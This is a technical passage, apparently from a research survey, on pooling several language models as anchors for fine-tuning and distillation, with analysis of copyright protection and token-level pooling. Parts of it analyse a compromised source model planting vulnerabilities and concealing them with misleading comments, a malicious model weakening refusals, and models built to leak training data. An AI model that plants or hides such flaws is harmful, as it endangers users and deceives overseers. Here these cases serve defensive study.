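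*Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Wagner, 2009) shows that a pooling rule is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning that specifies how much the odds change, as opposed to the final probabilities. Geometric pooling therefore commutes with cutting the odds of harmful output tenfold, but not with setting its rate to 1%. In the earlier example of two models with different safe phrasings, each model produced harmful output 1% of the time, but their geometric pool did so 83% of the time. A developer with a target rate should therefore apply it after geometric pooling. A linear pool meets the target in either order, although the distribution of wordings may differ.

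### How much consistency is worth

The philosophical case for consistency relies largely on betting arguments. Russell and colleagues imagine a company board that averages its members' probabilities. Half the members give one factory a two-thirds chance of success and another a one-third chance, and the other half think the reverse. A broker who knows this can sell the board one bet now and another after the first factory's outcome is known, so that the company pays $38,000 and always gets back $37,000. An anchor doesn't place bets, and a developer who pools once before training gives nobody the opportunity to sell such a pair of bets. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a more general objection from the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek, that a pooled distribution isn't one person's belief and so needn't behave like one.

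Dietrich and List's concern about manipulation is more relevant. If order matters, someone can influence the outcome by choosing when information arrives. In a training pipeline, an engineer who moved the pooling step for convenience could raise the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 54% without changing the reward or the sources.

But order-consistency is a weak reason to choose a rule for safety, because a rule can give the same bad result in either order. If the behaviour in the table is harmful, both of the minimum pool's results, 11% and 24%, are better than the geometric pool's 33%, and if it is desirable, both of the linear pool's results are better. Order-consistency does save work for developers who want to combine models they have already tuned.

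With an inconsistent rule, the order of pooling and fine-tuning affects safety. In the example with rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, the high-scoring source stays at a third of the final mixture if the developer tunes each source before averaging, but makes up 79% if the developer pools first. Tuning first is safer for a developer who distrusts the reward function, but it requires a separate training run for every source.

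### When training departs from the ideal update

Even geometric pooling gives the same result in either order only if every run reaches the optimum for the same $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. Stopping at a threshold fixes how far each model moves, so the effective $\beta$ varies from run to run. If every run in the table's example stopped at 0.5 nats, geometric pooling would give the behaviour a probability of 37% if the developer pooled first and 43% if they tuned first.

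Korbak and colleagues separate two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. The target distribution may describe what people want poorly, or training may fail to reach it. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain some observed regularities, such as reward growing roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The view also offers little guidance on settings such as the learning rate.

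Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove, in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, that supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's probability to zero. Reverse-KL training toward a target that includes both behaviours keeps the old one in theory, but small batches may contain no examples of it, and training can then proceed as if the behaviour didn't exist. Replaying old examples with suitable weights prevents this without changing the target.

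These failures affect the two orders differently. If separate fine-tuning nearly eliminates a rare but valuable behaviour from one source, pooling the models geometrically afterwards carries much of that loss into the combined model, even if the other sources kept the behaviour. If the developer pools first, the anchor still contains the behaviour at its original pooled rate, and the penalty helps preserve it during fine-tuning.

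## Behaviours that only one source makes likely

When one source produces a behaviour fairly often and the others almost never do, the choice of pooling rule can change the behaviour's rate in the anchor by a factor of more than 50,000. The behaviour might be a planted vulnerability or a good habit that only one developer managed to train.

Suppose three equally weighted models usually give the same ordinary answer to a prompt. The first gives a harmful output with probability 0.2, and the second gives a valuable output with probability 0.2. Each of the other probabilities for these two outputs is one in a million, and the ordinary answer has the remaining probability in each model.

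The table applies to either of the two special outputs. The lead needed is again the reward advantage divided by $\beta$ at which the policy produces the output as often as the ordinary answer. The last column shows how often the policy produces the output if that output earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Pool | Probability in the anchor | Lead needed | Rate after training |
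|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.067 | 2.6 | 99.9% |
| Geometric | 0.000068 | 9.6 | 60% |
| Harmonic | 0.0000018 | 13.3 | 3.7% |
| Minimum | 0.0000013 | 13.6 | 2.7% |
| Median | 0.0000013 | 13.6 | 2.7% |
| Multiplicative | about $3\times10^{-13}$ | 28.8 | below 0.000001% |

One row covers both outputs because every rule treats them alike. Swapping the names of the two outputs and the names of the first two sources leaves all the probabilities the same, so a rule that uses only those probabilities and weights the sources equally can't favour the valuable output over the harmful one. Favouring the valuable output requires outside information, such as a reward function or a reason to trust one source more.

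Quality alone is a poor reason to trust a source. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted when it looked like the most elegant option. The generator later turned out to contain a National Security Agency backdoor.

Pooling cautiously with the geometric anchor is much safer when the reward function is unreliable, but it loses a great deal when the reward function is reliable. Suppose the ordinary answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the valuable output gets 1, again with $\beta=0.1$. If the reward function correctly gives the harmful output 0, the policy trained with the linear anchor produces the valuable output 92% of the time and the harmful one 0.004% of the time. With the geometric anchor, it produces the valuable output only 1% of the time. But if the reward function wrongly gives the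 harmful output 1 as well, the harmful output appears 48% of the time with the linear anchor and 1% with the geometric one.

### How low the other sources go

The one-in-a-million probability was arbitrary, and several results depend heavily on it. The next table shows the lead that the first source's special output needs when we change one feature of the example at a time.

| Pool | Original example | Other sources at 0.001 | First two sources only | First source weighted 0.6, others 0.2 |
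|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Geometric | 9.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Harmonic | 13.3 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Minimum | 13.6 | 6.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Median | 13.6 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 13.6 |

Each tenfold cut in the other sources' probabilities raises the required lead by $1.5\beta$ under the geometric pool, by $2.3\beta$ under the harmonic, minimum and median pools, and by almost nothing under the linear pool.

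This sensitivity is a problem because very small probabilities are hard to measure. If testers draw 10,000 responses from a model and never see a behaviour, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but the rate could be one in a billion. The lead under the geometric pool differs by $8.4\beta$ between those two rates. A developer can calculate a model's exact probability for one response, but a behaviour usually covers far too many responses to add up their probabilities.

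Ordinary training doesn't set very small probabilities precisely. If a model assigns an output a probability of one in a million when the correct value is one in a billion, its loss rises by only about a millionth of a nat on each example where the output doesn't occur. Two models that behave identically in every test can therefore have very different power to veto an output.

The last two columns show how the median depends on the make-up of the group. With two sources, it equals the linear pool, so it no longer resists a lone source. An ordinary median ignores weights. With a weighted median, a source with more than half the weight would determine every value by itself, which would reduce the required lead in the last column to $1.4\beta$.

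Some rules lie between the linear and geometric pools and don't depend much on tiny probabilities. For the generalized mean with a power $\tau$ above 0 and no greater than 1, the pool's value for any response is at least $w_i^{1/\tau}p_i(y)$, and rescaling can only raise it. A policy that copies source $i$ therefore has a KL divergence from the anchor of at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

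A power of 1 gives the linear pool's limit of $\ln(1/w_i)$, and a power of 0.5 doubles it. In the original example, a power of 0.5 means the special output needs a lead of $3.7\beta$, even if the other sources' probabilities fall to zero. By setting the power, the developer can choose how large a lead a one-source behaviour needs, instead of leaving it to numbers nobody can measure well. The harmful and valuable outputs still need the same lead.

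### Adding probability and removing it

A bad source can do damage by making a harmful output likely or a good one unlikely. Suppose two honest sources give an output the same probability, and a third can give it any probability. The table shows how far the third source can move the pool's value before rescaling.

| Pool | Highest value if the honest sources give 0.000001 | Lowest value if the honest sources give 0.9 |
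|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| Geometric | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Harmonic | 0.0000015 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Median | 0.000001 | 0.9 |

The geometric pool multiplies the honest sources' contribution by the cube root of the third source's probability. That factor can't exceed 1, so the third source can raise the value by only a limited amount, but it can lower it to zero. The linear pool limits the change in either direction to the source's weight of one third, but that is still a large increase in the probability of a harmful output. Under the median, the value stays between the two honest sources' values.

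Refusals show what removal can do. Suppose two models refuse a dangerous request 90% of the time, and a third, which nobody trained to refuse, does so one time in a million. If we treat compliance as a single output, the pools refuse at these rates after rescaling:

- linear, 60%;
- geometric, 4.1%;
- harmonic, 0.002%;
- minimum, 0.001%;
- median, 90%.

If a developer adds a capable third model without safety training to a geometric or minimum pool, the pool could lose most of the refusals that the other two models provide, even if the third model wasn't designed to cause harm.

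A source can also defeat the protection against added probability by removing probability from the ordinary answer. Suppose the two honest sources give the harmful output one time in a million and the ordinary answer otherwise, while the third source gives the ordinary answer one time in a trillion and the harmful output otherwise. Before rescaling, the minimum pool assigns one in a million to the harmful output and one in a trillion to the ordinary answer. After rescaling, it gives the harmful output 99.9999% of the time. The geometric pool gives it half the time, the linear pool a third of the time, and the median pool one time in a million, as the honest sources do.

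When one source promotes a bad output, the geometric and minimum pools keep it unlikely only if that source also leaves the ordinary answers reasonably likely. Abstaining instead of rescaling removes this condition for the minimum pool, because the harmful output then stays at a probability of one in a million. A single round of consensus sampling that treats two of the three sources as safe does better, giving the ordinary answer half the time and otherwise almost always abstaining.

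The median is the only pool here that resists a minority of models whether they raise or lower a behaviour's probability, but it also preserves whatever the majority does. If only one of three models admits its mistakes, the median removes that habit as thoroughly as it would remove a vulnerability planted in one model. It can also fail when the honest models word their responses differently.

### Copyrighted text as a test case

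Researchers have studied one-source behaviour most closely in work on copyright. A model may memorize and repeat a passage from its training data, while a model trained on other data would almost never produce the same words. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses that difference to define a form of protection.

For each copyrighted work $C$, they take a "safe" model that had no access to $C$ during training. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, its divergence from the corresponding safe model is at most $k$ bits. In the stricter version, the divergence is the largest log-ratio over all outputs:

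$$\max_y \log_2\frac{p(y)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y)}\le k.$$

It follows that $p(E)\le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(E)$ for any set $E$ of outputs. If $E$ contains everything substantially similar to $C$, the safe model should produce an output in $E$ only by an extraordinary coincidence, so a model within a few bits of the safe one should hardly ever produce one either.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the data into two parts and train a model on each. If each work appears in only one part, at least one model never saw it, and nobody has to know which. They then pool the two models, using the rescaled minimum for the strict version of the definition and the equal-weight geometric pool for a version based on KL divergence.

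The bounds depend on how much the two models have in common. The minimum pool satisfies the definition with

$$k\le\log_2\frac{1}{\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the overlap. The geometric pool satisfies the KL version with $k\le 2\log_2(1/F)$, where $F$ is the total of the geometric means before rescaling. If a work can appear in up to $m$ training examples, the developer needs $m+1$ parts. The minimum pool's bound keeps its form, but the factor of 2 in the geometric pool's bound becomes $m+1$.

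In the simplest example, each of two models outputs its own copyrighted text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both share. Because neither model ever produces the other's text, both pools return exactly the shared distribution and so never output either text.

The same guarantee applies to other behaviours, with a compromised model in place of the one that saw the text. In the three-source example, the overlap is 0.8, so the minimum pool's harm rate is at most 1.25 times that of either of the two sources that almost never give the harmful output. Its actual rate, 1.25 in a million, equals that limit.

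The KL version constrains rare outputs much less. The geometric pool in the example diverges from the third source by less than a thousandth of a bit, but it produces the harmful output 68 times as often. KL divergence is an average over outputs, so an output that rare contributes almost nothing to it. To turn a KL bound into a limit on copying, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the log-ratio between the two models is rarely far from its average.

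Their image experiment added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The copies made up about 2% of the training data, and each of the two half-models memorized one picture. Instead of pooling the half-models, they sampled images from a model trained on all the data and rejected any image whose probability was more than $2^{500}$ times what either half-model gave it. This removed 3.5% of the samples, and none of the 2,000 images they drew from the filtered model was a copy. The formal bound of about 501 bits is loose, but it may still rule out exact copies, because they estimate that a model without access to a particular image would produce it with probability near $2^{-7680}$. The bound is less informative about images that are merely similar.

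They also trained pairs of small language models on separate parts of C4, a collection of web text, and pooled them one token at a time. The pools predicted text slightly better than the original models. For the 350-million-parameter pair, the loss fell from 3.20 to 3.16 with the minimum pool and to 3.13 with the geometric pool. The average bound on divergence per token was 7% of the token distribution's entropy with the minimum pool and 1.7% with the geometric pool. This is good evidence that cautious pooling doesn't have to reduce quality when the sources are similar. The language experiment didn't measure copying.

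### Verbatim copying within the definition

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce their training data word for word. (This is Aloni Cohen, not the Cohen whose argument about imitators appeared earlier.)

The first proof, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, relies on rescaling. In it, a training method stores each work under a description of its ideas, and the model returns the work whenever a prompt matches that description. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user who writes such a prompt has copied nothing. One half-model was trained on the work, and given the prompt, it assigns the work probability 1 and every other output probability 0. The other half-model was not trained on the work but gives it a tiny positive probability, as it does every text. The minimum of the two probabilities is therefore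 zero for every output except the copyrighted work, and rescaling raises the work's probability to 1.

This is the same failure as in the example where a bad source vetoed the ordinary answer. The failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound depends on the overlap for each prompt. If the second half-model assigns the work a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the theorem allows a divergence of 1,000 bits, which is enough to permit copying with certainty.

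The second proof shows that even requiring the same small $k$ for every prompt does not protect the training data from a user who can ask many questions. For any fixed $k$ above zero, Cohen constructs a model that stays within $k$ bits of random coin flips but allows a user to recover the entire training set with probability above 99%. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with $1/k$. For example, a model that answers "heads" 51% of the time is within 0.03 bits of a fair coin, but a user who sees enough flips can tell which way it leans, and can use different prompts to learn different bits of the data.

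Cohen also discusses VA3, an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that repeatedly queries image generators protected by the rejection method. The attack reliably obtained images that infringed on a chosen work. This result may not hold for the original protection, because they attacked a different version of it.

These are serious objections to calling the definition proof of copyright protection, but they are less damaging to pooling as a practical precaution. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. Both proofs use models built specifically to leak. Abstention prevents the first failure, since the unrescaled minimum would give the copyrighted work a probability of only $2^{-1000}$. (Cohen notes that the rejection method may instead run forever on such a prompt.)

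Repeated queries are a problem for safety too. If the minimum pool in the three-source example answers a million similar prompts, it has a 71% chance of giving the harmful output at least once. Kalai and colleagues warn that their guarantee holds for one prompt at a time and that leakage can accumulate.

Cohen's alternative relies on differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can change the resulting model. The protection then covers everything a user does with the model, over any number of queries. The method requires a dataset in which no copyrighted expression appears in more than one item, which Cohen considers feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for pretraining a large model.

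### Knowing which source to trust

Later copyright work also relies on knowing which model is safe. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a small model trained only on openly licensed text with a much larger one that may have memorized protected books. For each token, the method finds the distribution closest to the large model that stays within a KL budget of the safe one. This distribution is a geometric pool whose weights change from token to token. The large model can have all the weight when the two nearly agree, but the safe model gets more when they disagree sharply. The method saves unused budget for later tokens and starts with a smaller budget when the prompt looks memorized.

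The researchers tested excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, with a 1.8-billion-parameter safe model and Llama 3.1 70B as the risky one. They compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the risky model's extra copying. In a separate test of biography writing, web sources supported 53% of the claims from their method, compared with 9% for the safe model alone and 20% for CP-Fuse, a pooling method that treats neither source as more trustworthy. CP-Fuse was at a disadvantage because it was designed for two similarly capable models that had memorized different works.

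The budget is the same for every prompt, so Cohen's first construction doesn't apply, but the formal guarantee is loose. At 1 nat per token, a 200-token response has a total budget of 200 nats, enough to copy about 67 tokens word for word from a passage on which the safe model's loss is 3 nats per token. The measured reduction in copying is therefore more reassuring than the bound. The method also gives no protection if the developer is wrong about which model is safe.

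### One malicious model among six

Few studies directly test pools with a deliberately corrupted source. In the most relevant one, *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists with one malicious model, all derived from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made one kind of malicious model by fine-tuning on wrong or unsafe answers, and another by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed.

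One method averages the models' logits, the scores that determine each token's probability. This is an equal-weight geometric pool applied token by token. Two others merge the models' weights, and two more use a router to send each prompt to a single model. The table shows scores on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it shouldn't fulfil.

| Method | No malicious model | Fine-tuned on bad answers | Reversed reward |
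|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.454 |
| Merged weights (greedy soup) | 0.444 | 0.449 | 0.430 |
| Merged weights (DARE TIES) | 0.549 | 0.540 | 0.529 |
| Language model as router | 0.568 | 0.386 | 0.368 |
| Graph network as router | 0.613 | 0.182 | 0.184 |

Routing did badly because the router could hand whole prompts to the malicious model. Averaging logits lost little on this test and nothing on average over ten benchmarks. Yang and colleagues attribute the small loss to each model's small share of the total, which agrees with the theory. Under a geometric pool, a source with a weight of one sixth changes the odds of declining by only the sixth root of its own effect. If the malicious model's odds of declining were one seventh of the others', the pool's odds would fall by a factor of about 1.4. The score would then drop from 0.499 to roughly 0.42, which is a somewhat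 larger drop than either one in the table.

Small positive weights seem to matter here. Another method gives the worst model a negative weight: it subtracts the worst model's logits from the best model's, then adds a multiple of that difference to the best model's logits. This method's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 0.565 to 0.371 with the first kind of malicious model and to 0.220 with the second.

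Merging weights gave mixed results. Greedy soup adds models in order of performance and keeps only those that help, so it can leave the malicious one out. DARE TIES has no such check, and its score on a graph-reasoning test fell from 0.518 to 0.145 when the merge included the reversed-reward model, though its CocoNot score hardly changed. The pooling rules' limits on a single source's influence don't apply to merged weights.

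Yang and colleagues also used an outside judge or reward model to identify and exclude suspicious models. This recovered most of the lost performance, but they tested it only with routing and with methods in which models exchange text.

The results for averaged logits are encouraging, but the conditions favoured pooling. The models shared a checkpoint, so they probably overlapped far more than models from different companies would. Yang and colleagues didn't test minimum, harmonic or median pools, or fine-tune a policy toward any pool. Their malicious models also behaved badly across whole categories of prompts, which benchmark averages can detect. A vulnerability that one source inserts on one prompt in ten thousand would barely change any score in the table.

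## Whether to pool whole responses or single tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and its probability for a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A developer can therefore apply a pooling rule to the sources' probabilities for whole responses, or to their next-token distributions separately at each position. The two methods generally give different anchors, even with the same rule and weights. The guarantees in earlier sections mostly concern whole responses, but according to Chan and colleagues, most software for combining language models works token by token.

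### Linear pooling with shifting weights

Write $y_{<t}$ for the text before position $t$. Under a linear pool of whole responses, the probability of the next token is the pool's probability for the longer text divided by its probability for the shorter one:

$$q(y_t\mid y_{<t})=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_{<t})\,p_i(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y_{<t})}=\sum_i w_i(t)\,p_i(y_t\mid y_{<t}),\qquad w_i(t)=\frac{w_i\,p_i(y_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y_{<t})}.$$

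Mixing whole responses is the same as mixing next-token distributions with weights that change as the text grows. Each weight is the Bayesian posterior probability that its source is writing the response, so a source gains weight when it gave the existing text a higher probability than the others did.

Suppose one of three equally weighted sources plants a vulnerability with probability 0.2, and the other two each do so one time in a million. Once the vulnerability appears in the text, the first source's weight rises from a third to more than 99.99%. If that source then hides the flaw behind a misleading comment 90% of the time, so does the pool, even if the other two would add such a comment to the same code only 1% of the time. Once part of a source's behaviour appears in the text, the rest becomes likely too. If no vulnerability appears, the first source's weight falls only to 29%.

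Over a long response, the linear pool's weights usually concentrate on the source that gives the text the highest probability. If three equally weighted sources give a response log-probabilities of −200, −230 and −260, the linear pool gives it −201.1, the geometric pool −230 and the minimum −260, all before rescaling. A penalty toward the linear pool is therefore close to a penalty toward the nearest source, so a model that imitates one source incurs only a small penalty.

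### Fixed weights at every token

A developer can avoid the jump by keeping the weights at one third throughout. The misleading comment then follows the vulnerability 31% of the time instead of 90%, and the two appear together in 2% of responses instead of 6%.

Fixed weights also increase the penalty for imitating one source over a long response. With the earlier three sources, which differ by 0.05 nats per token, copying one for a thousand tokens incurs a penalty of about 17 nats instead of at most 1.1. The geometric pool gives roughly the same penalty, because averaging probabilities and averaging their logarithms give nearly the same result when the sources differ only slightly. The argument by Cohen and colleagues against Bayesian imitators also depends on shifting weights, which let the hypotheses that predicted a harmful plan dominate the mixture once the plan begins.

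But token pooling with fixed weights loses most of the advantages of linear pooling. Suppose one source always states lengths in metres and another always in feet, whatever the text already contains, and a response states two lengths. Neither source ever mixes units, and nor does the linear pool of whole responses, but the token pool with equal fixed weights mixes them half the time. This violates event unanimity, and testers can no longer calculate the pool's rate of a fault by averaging the sources' rates. Real models tend to continue with the units already in the text, so the effect would usually be weaker.

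Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compared linear pooling of whole responses with linear pooling of single tokens at fixed weights, on translation and speech recognition. Token pooling did slightly better, with an error rate of 11.3% instead of 12.6% on a difficult speech test and translation scores 0.2 points higher. They suspect that this is because their search method also chooses one token at a time. The models in each pool differed only in their random starting points, so the comparison is weak evidence about pooling models that behave differently.

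### The charge for disagreement

With geometric pooling, the difference between the two methods has an exact form. The reverse KL divergence over whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over text that the policy writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,p_{i,t}),$$

where $\pi_t$ and $p_{i,t}$ are the next-token distributions given the text so far. Let $Z_t=\sum_v\prod_i p_{i,t}(v)^{w_i}$, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and let $g_t$ be the rescaled token pool, $g_t(v)=\prod_i p_{i,t}(v)^{w_i}/Z_t$. Applying the identity for several reverse KL penalties at each token gives

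$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_i)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,g_t)-\log Z_t\Big].$$

The term $-\log Z_t$ is zero when the sources agree about the next token and grows as they diverge. It penalizes the policy for this disagreement by the same amount whichever token the policy chooses next.

For whole responses, the corresponding term was constant for each prompt and didn't affect the best policy. With single tokens, $Z_t$ depends on the text the policy has written so far, so the policy can reduce the total penalty by writing text on which the sources agree. If the developer uses the rescaled token pools as the anchor, this penalty disappears. However, compared with the geometric pool of whole responses, each response's probability is then divided by the product of its $Z_t$ values, which favours responses that pass through points where the sources disagree.

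Two examples show that dropping the penalty can help or harm. The first is the earlier shared-fault example, in which two sources share a 1% fault and word their safe answers differently, except that the safe answers now begin with the same token. In the second, each source is equally likely to begin a program with either of two openings. After the first opening, both write the same sound code. After the second, one source writes flawed code and the other writes sound code, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing the opposite.

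| Rate of harmful or flawed output | Geometric pool of whole responses | Geometric pool rescaled at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault, safe answers worded differently | 83% | 1% |
| Disagreement after one of two openings | 0.1% | 25% |

In the first example, every source gives harm a 1% chance at the first token, and the token pool keeps that rate because later differences in wording can't change it. In the second, the penalty after the disputed opening is 6.2 nats, so the pool of whole responses almost never produces that opening. The token pool produces it half the time, and then writes flawed and sound code equally often.

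The charge also explains why the geometric pool shifts probability toward short stock replies. In the earlier example with thousand-token answers, the charge is about 17 nats for a useful answer. An empty reply that every source gives one time in a million has a negative log probability of only 13.8 nats, so pooling whole responses raises the rate of empty replies to 95%. With token pools, the choice between stopping at once and starting an answer depends only on the first token, so the rate stays near one in a million.

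If a developer applies the minimum rule by taking the smallest probability at each token and never rescales, the product can't exceed any source's probability for the whole response. This is the same guarantee that the unrescaled minimum over whole responses provides. Rescaling at each token gradually removes that guarantee. If the sources share 95% of their next-token probability at every position, a thousand rescalings can raise a response's log-probability by 51 nats.

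### Which pool a training run reaches

A developer can drop the disagreement charge from training without meaning to. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a student on a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties toward several teachers. The student writes a response, and the code then treats that text as fixed while it adjusts the student's next-token probabilities. $Z_t$ doesn't depend on those probabilities, so the paper replaces the sum with a single penalty toward the rescaled token pool and gets the same gradient.

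But this gradient omits the effect of each token on later disagreement. Reinforcement learning that counts later penalties against earlier tokens moves the model toward the geometric pool of whole responses, while training that treats the text as fixed moves it toward the token pools. The same written objective can therefore lead to either anchor, so the sum of penalties in *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't by itself establish which geometric pool the model is trained toward.

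Sun and colleagues also vary the weight on each teacher from token to token, but without Bayesian updating. For each teacher, they measure how far its next-token preferences have moved from a checkpoint that all the teachers share, and divide by that teacher's average movement. They then set the weights in proportion to the seventh power of the results. With three specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, the student's average score rose from 24.9 to 30.0. Equal weights gave 28.0, and using labels to match each prompt to the right specialist gave 30.2.

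This weighting is a clever way to find the relevant specialist, but it would be dangerous if one teacher were compromised. If fine-tuning had taught a teacher to plant a vulnerability, it would probably differ most from the checkpoint at the tokens where it did so, and a teacher with twice the relative movement of the other two gets 98% of the weight.

### Sampling from a pool of whole responses

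Chan and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and pooled the two resulting distributions by multiplying their probabilities. A good pool should favour people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each one twice, once by multiplying and rescaling at every token and once by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings. As a check, they also scored the completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this check, and the token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090.

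The token-level pool gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a plausible start under both prompts, but few of its continuations are likely under both. Rescaling after each token removes the penalty for reaching a prefix after which the two distributions overlap so little. This is a toy test, and the 200 completions came from the token-level method, but it shows that the two pools can rank the same strings very differently.

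Sampling exactly from most whole-response pools is impractical, because the right probability for the next token depends on every possible continuation. (The linear pool is an exception.) Chan and colleagues instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which works as follows:

1. Start several partial responses in parallel.
2. Extend each by one token, drawn from an approximate pool.
3. Adjust each partial response's weight by comparing the rule's value for the text so far with the probability of having drawn it.
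4. When a few partial responses hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the light ones.

The weighted collection of finished responses approaches the true pool as the number of parallel responses grows. Most of their experiments use ten.

They tested four rules on five tasks with three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4). In the results below, the two sources are the same model with two prompts. Each figure is the average accuracy over the three models, and the second column shows the accuracy with each model's better prompt alone.

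| Task | Better prompt | Minimum | Geometric | Linear | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 25.6% | 29.4% | 28.5% | 24.8% | 23.5% |
| Writing database queries | 42.6% | 44.9% | 44.6% | 41.8% | 40.8% |
| Writing JSON data to a specification | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 57.9% | 61.3% | 62.8% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 69.6% | 68.4% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 64.0% |

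The minimum and geometric pools beat the better prompt on every task except multiple choice. The linear pool never beat it, as the theory predicts, because the linear pool's expected accuracy is the weighted mean of its sources' accuracies. Chan and colleagues suggest that pooling helps most when both sources are moderately good on the same question, because the pool can then concentrate on the correct answers they share.

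But ten parallel responses give only a rough approximation. On database queries, Llama scored 36.8% and 36.9% with the two prompts, and their linear pool scored 39.3%. An exact linear pool can't score higher than both prompts. On mathematics, Phi-4 scored 15.4% and 5.3%, and the linear pool scored 3.9% instead of about 10%. There is also only modest evidence that approximating the whole-response pool works better than pooling tokens. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the approximation raised accuracy from 26.6% to 29.0% with the minimum pool and from 26.2% to 28.5% with the geometric pool, but the error ranges overlap.

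These figures measure how often a sample from the pool is correct, not how safely a model behaves after training with the pool as its anchor. The tasks also favour consensus, because correct answers are often short or standardized and so tend to overlap across sources, while mistakes can vary. In the shared-fault example, the same concentration on common outputs raised harm from 1% to 83%.

### When tokenizers differ

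Token pooling requires every source to divide text into the same tokens. Models from different companies usually don't. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, so their next-token distributions cover different sets of tokens. Existing workarounds combine the vocabularies or match tokens by similarity.

Chan and colleagues avoid the mismatch by converting every model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. Several token sequences can produce the same byte string, so the conversion has to add up their probabilities, and in practice it keeps only the most likely sequences. Working over bytes is much slower. On the JSON task, one model took about 0.3 seconds per answer, token pooling about 2 seconds, and sequential Monte Carlo over tokens just under 5 seconds. Sequential Monte Carlo over bytes took between 76 and 155 seconds.

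A penalty toward a pool of whole responses is much easier to compute, because the policy has already written the text. Each source can tokenize that text in its own way and return one log-probability for the whole response, so the sources don't need a shared vocabulary. This slightly understates each source's probability because it ignores less common tokenizations of the same text.

### What training has to compute

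With reverse KL and a fixed penalty coefficient, the developer can ignore the normalizer of any pool of whole responses, because it is constant for each prompt. To apply the pooling rule, such as an average or a minimum, the developer needs only each source's log-probability for the response. The normalizer does matter if the developer sets a hard cap on divergence, except with the linear pool, where it is always one. Forward KL requires sampling text from the anchor, which is easy only for the linear pool.

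Rescaled token pools need a normalizer at every position, but each is a simple sum over the vocabulary. The data can be large, though. For a thousand-token response, five sources and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the full distributions contain 500 million numbers, or about a gigabyte at two bytes each. Scoring only the tokens that the policy wrote requires 5,000 numbers. As a compromise, Sun and colleagues use the student's 128 most likely tokens at each position.

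Developers differ on whether full distributions are worth the extra work. DeepSeek uses them because they give steadier gradients. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the engineering this required, including loading teachers only when needed and storing the output of each teacher's last internal layer, from which the code later reconstructs the full distribution. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model distilled from seven specialists, describes the less demanding option of scoring only the tokens the student wrote.

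*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes scoring full distributions with five frozen teachers as demanding in both memory and speed. Its training system keeps the teachers in ordinary memory, moves them onto the GPUs one domain at a time, and starts scoring finished responses while the student is still generating others. This system and the one in *Motif 3* both send each response to a single teacher. A pooled anchor would need every source to score every response, so five sources would require about five times as much scoring.

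### Averaging weights instead

If the sources' weights are averaged into one network, only one model has to score each response. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) used such an average as the anchor for PPO, combining two copies of a pretrained model fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the trained policy beat ordinary PPO in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, but the win rates ranged only from 50.7% to 57.2%. The highest came from a benchmark with just 80 questions.

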